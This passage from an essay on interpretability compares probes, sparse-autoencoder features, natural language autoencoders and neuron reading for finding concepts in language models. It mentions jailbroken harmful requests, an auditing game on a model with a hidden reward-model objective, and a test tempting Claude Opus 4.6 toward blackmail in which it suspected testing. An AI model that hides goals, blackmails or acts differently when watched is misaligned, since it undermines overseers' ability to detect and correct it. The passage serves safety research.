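The most careful comparison concerns a social concept, whether a user means harm. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests. They disguised some of these requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises the classifiers had not seen.

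A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on this test, where guessing scores 0.5. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features fitted those examples but generalized less well to the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap to the probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples. So the reconstruction kept most of the information, but no single feature corresponded to it.

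The comparison slightly favoured the probes, because the researchers had used SAE features to clean the data. They had found from a feature for question marks that only the harmless set contained questions, a difference a probe might otherwise have learned to rely on.

In a discussion of these results, Marks, the first author of the auditing-game study, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise. Nanda, a co-author of the tests, replied that a gap this large implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concept, unless harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model. Marks is right about generalisation, but his objection doesn't explain why single features failed on the training examples. That failure is direct evidence that no feature matched the concept as the datasets defined it.

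It is less clear whether the model has that concept. Smith and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine many simpler concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the right ones badly or missed some. They suspect a mixture of causes. One commenter proposed that the model might have its own, slightly different notion of harm. If so, an auditor could find a feature for that notion and wrongly reject it because it doesn't fit the test. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, though both studies tested detection rather than discovery.

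### Checks that need no dictionary

The simplest check uses only the model's behaviour. If the model gives different advice in two conversations that differ only in whether a friend is ashamed, some layer must represent something about that difference. The conversations need careful matching, because other differences in wording could also change the advice. If the advice stays the same, the model may still represent the shame without using it.

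Probes can check for a concept that doesn't affect the output. They should cover several layers, and some should be able to detect curved representations. A successful probe also needs a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues see the same danger in probes and SAEs, and want researchers to treat findings as statistical estimates, state the uncertainty and test the findings against explicit alternatives.

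An empty search needs the opposite control, a set of concepts the model certainly has. An auditor could pick 50 social concepts that probes detect reliably, then have a colleague run the same dictionary search without knowing which concepts were picked. If the search finds 15 of them, its detection rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. This measured rate can replace the invented chances in the calculation, and it accounts for failures at every step, even correlated ones. The rate for concepts nobody listed is probably lower, because people tend to list common ones.

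Probes and matched conversations require the auditor to name the concept. The Jacobian lens, described earlier, doesn't, because it computes a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that groups activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary results, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Because it reads out single tokens, it could display "grief", but a distinction with no word of its own would appear at best as a puzzling mixture of tokens.

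### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the activation again. Training reduces the average of

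$$\lVert x - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Nothing in this formula requires readable prose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised drift from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

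The descriptions revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. A stronger example of a concept nobody would have thought to train a probe for came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model switched to Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

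Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on the model from the auditing game. They trained both at the same layer on general text, without the invented documents about reward models. Agents using the SAE reported features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. That idea appeared in the NLA's descriptions, and agents using the NLA identified the cause of the model's behaviour without access to training data. The dictionary search was therefore empty for a concept that another method found, whereas in the Llama replication a ready-made SAE did have a connecting feature.

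The verbaliser started as a copy of the modified model, so it had learned about the documents itself and might mention them whatever the activation contained. However, an NLA trained on activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model often described single habits but never reward models, which counts against this concern. Earlier work had also found no reward-model features at later layers, so an auditor who used both methods there would have had two empty searches for the same reason.

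NLA descriptions also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and this rate did not fall with training. For example, a description might correctly identify a text as Korean history but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur on neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The verbaliser can also make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, while a linear probe has little capacity to do this.

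Finding nothing with an NLA is weak evidence too. In a test that tempted Claude Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This suspicion appeared less often in descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript than in the model's own writing, and it was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to the written remark. A description has room for only about 500 tokens, and training rewards whatever most improves the reconstruction, so a description can easily omit a faint concept, as a dictionary can. Coverage is also limited because each activation needs its own description, which makes the method impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

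### Reading the neurons themselves

Another proposal is to read the model's own neurons without any learned translation. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find one of the original examples of superposition.

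Cammarata thinks neurons mostly gain new jobs by extending old ones, so jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative ends separately, about 90% of ends had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

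In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which favours broad descriptions and makes the result less impressive. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

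If they are right, auditors would not miss a concept because a dictionary was too small or learned from the wrong text, since the neurons are all there from the start. But a concept may still need many neurons, in which case no single description would name it. The auditor also still has to choose text, write labels and filter a very long list. Even if every concept had its own neuron, the earlier calculation would give 33%, as in the row for perfect coverage. Dropping the weak activations hardly changes the average loss, but it could still remove a rare concept, since losing one would hardly change the average either.

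*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the text used to test it. Interpretability research originally aimed to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text may have a different one in those situations.

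### Anthropic's change of priorities

An empty search would be most convincing if researchers could list everything a model represents. Some hoped that SAEs would eventually make this possible, a plan known as enumerative safety. The two laboratories behind much of the work on large dictionaries have since moved away from this goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it was replacing ambitious reverse-engineering with work on specific safety problems.

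Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to Anthropic's need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, and to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while work on turning activations into text is going better. Tools that do this now support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

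These decisions are better evidence of what is useful soon than of what dictionaries contain. Marks, for example, had never counted on an exhaustive inventory, and thinks that if interpretability is going to be useful at all, vague and approximate versions should already be useful. That is a reasonable standard for finding problems, but arguing from an empty search that a concept is absent requires an exhaustive inventory.
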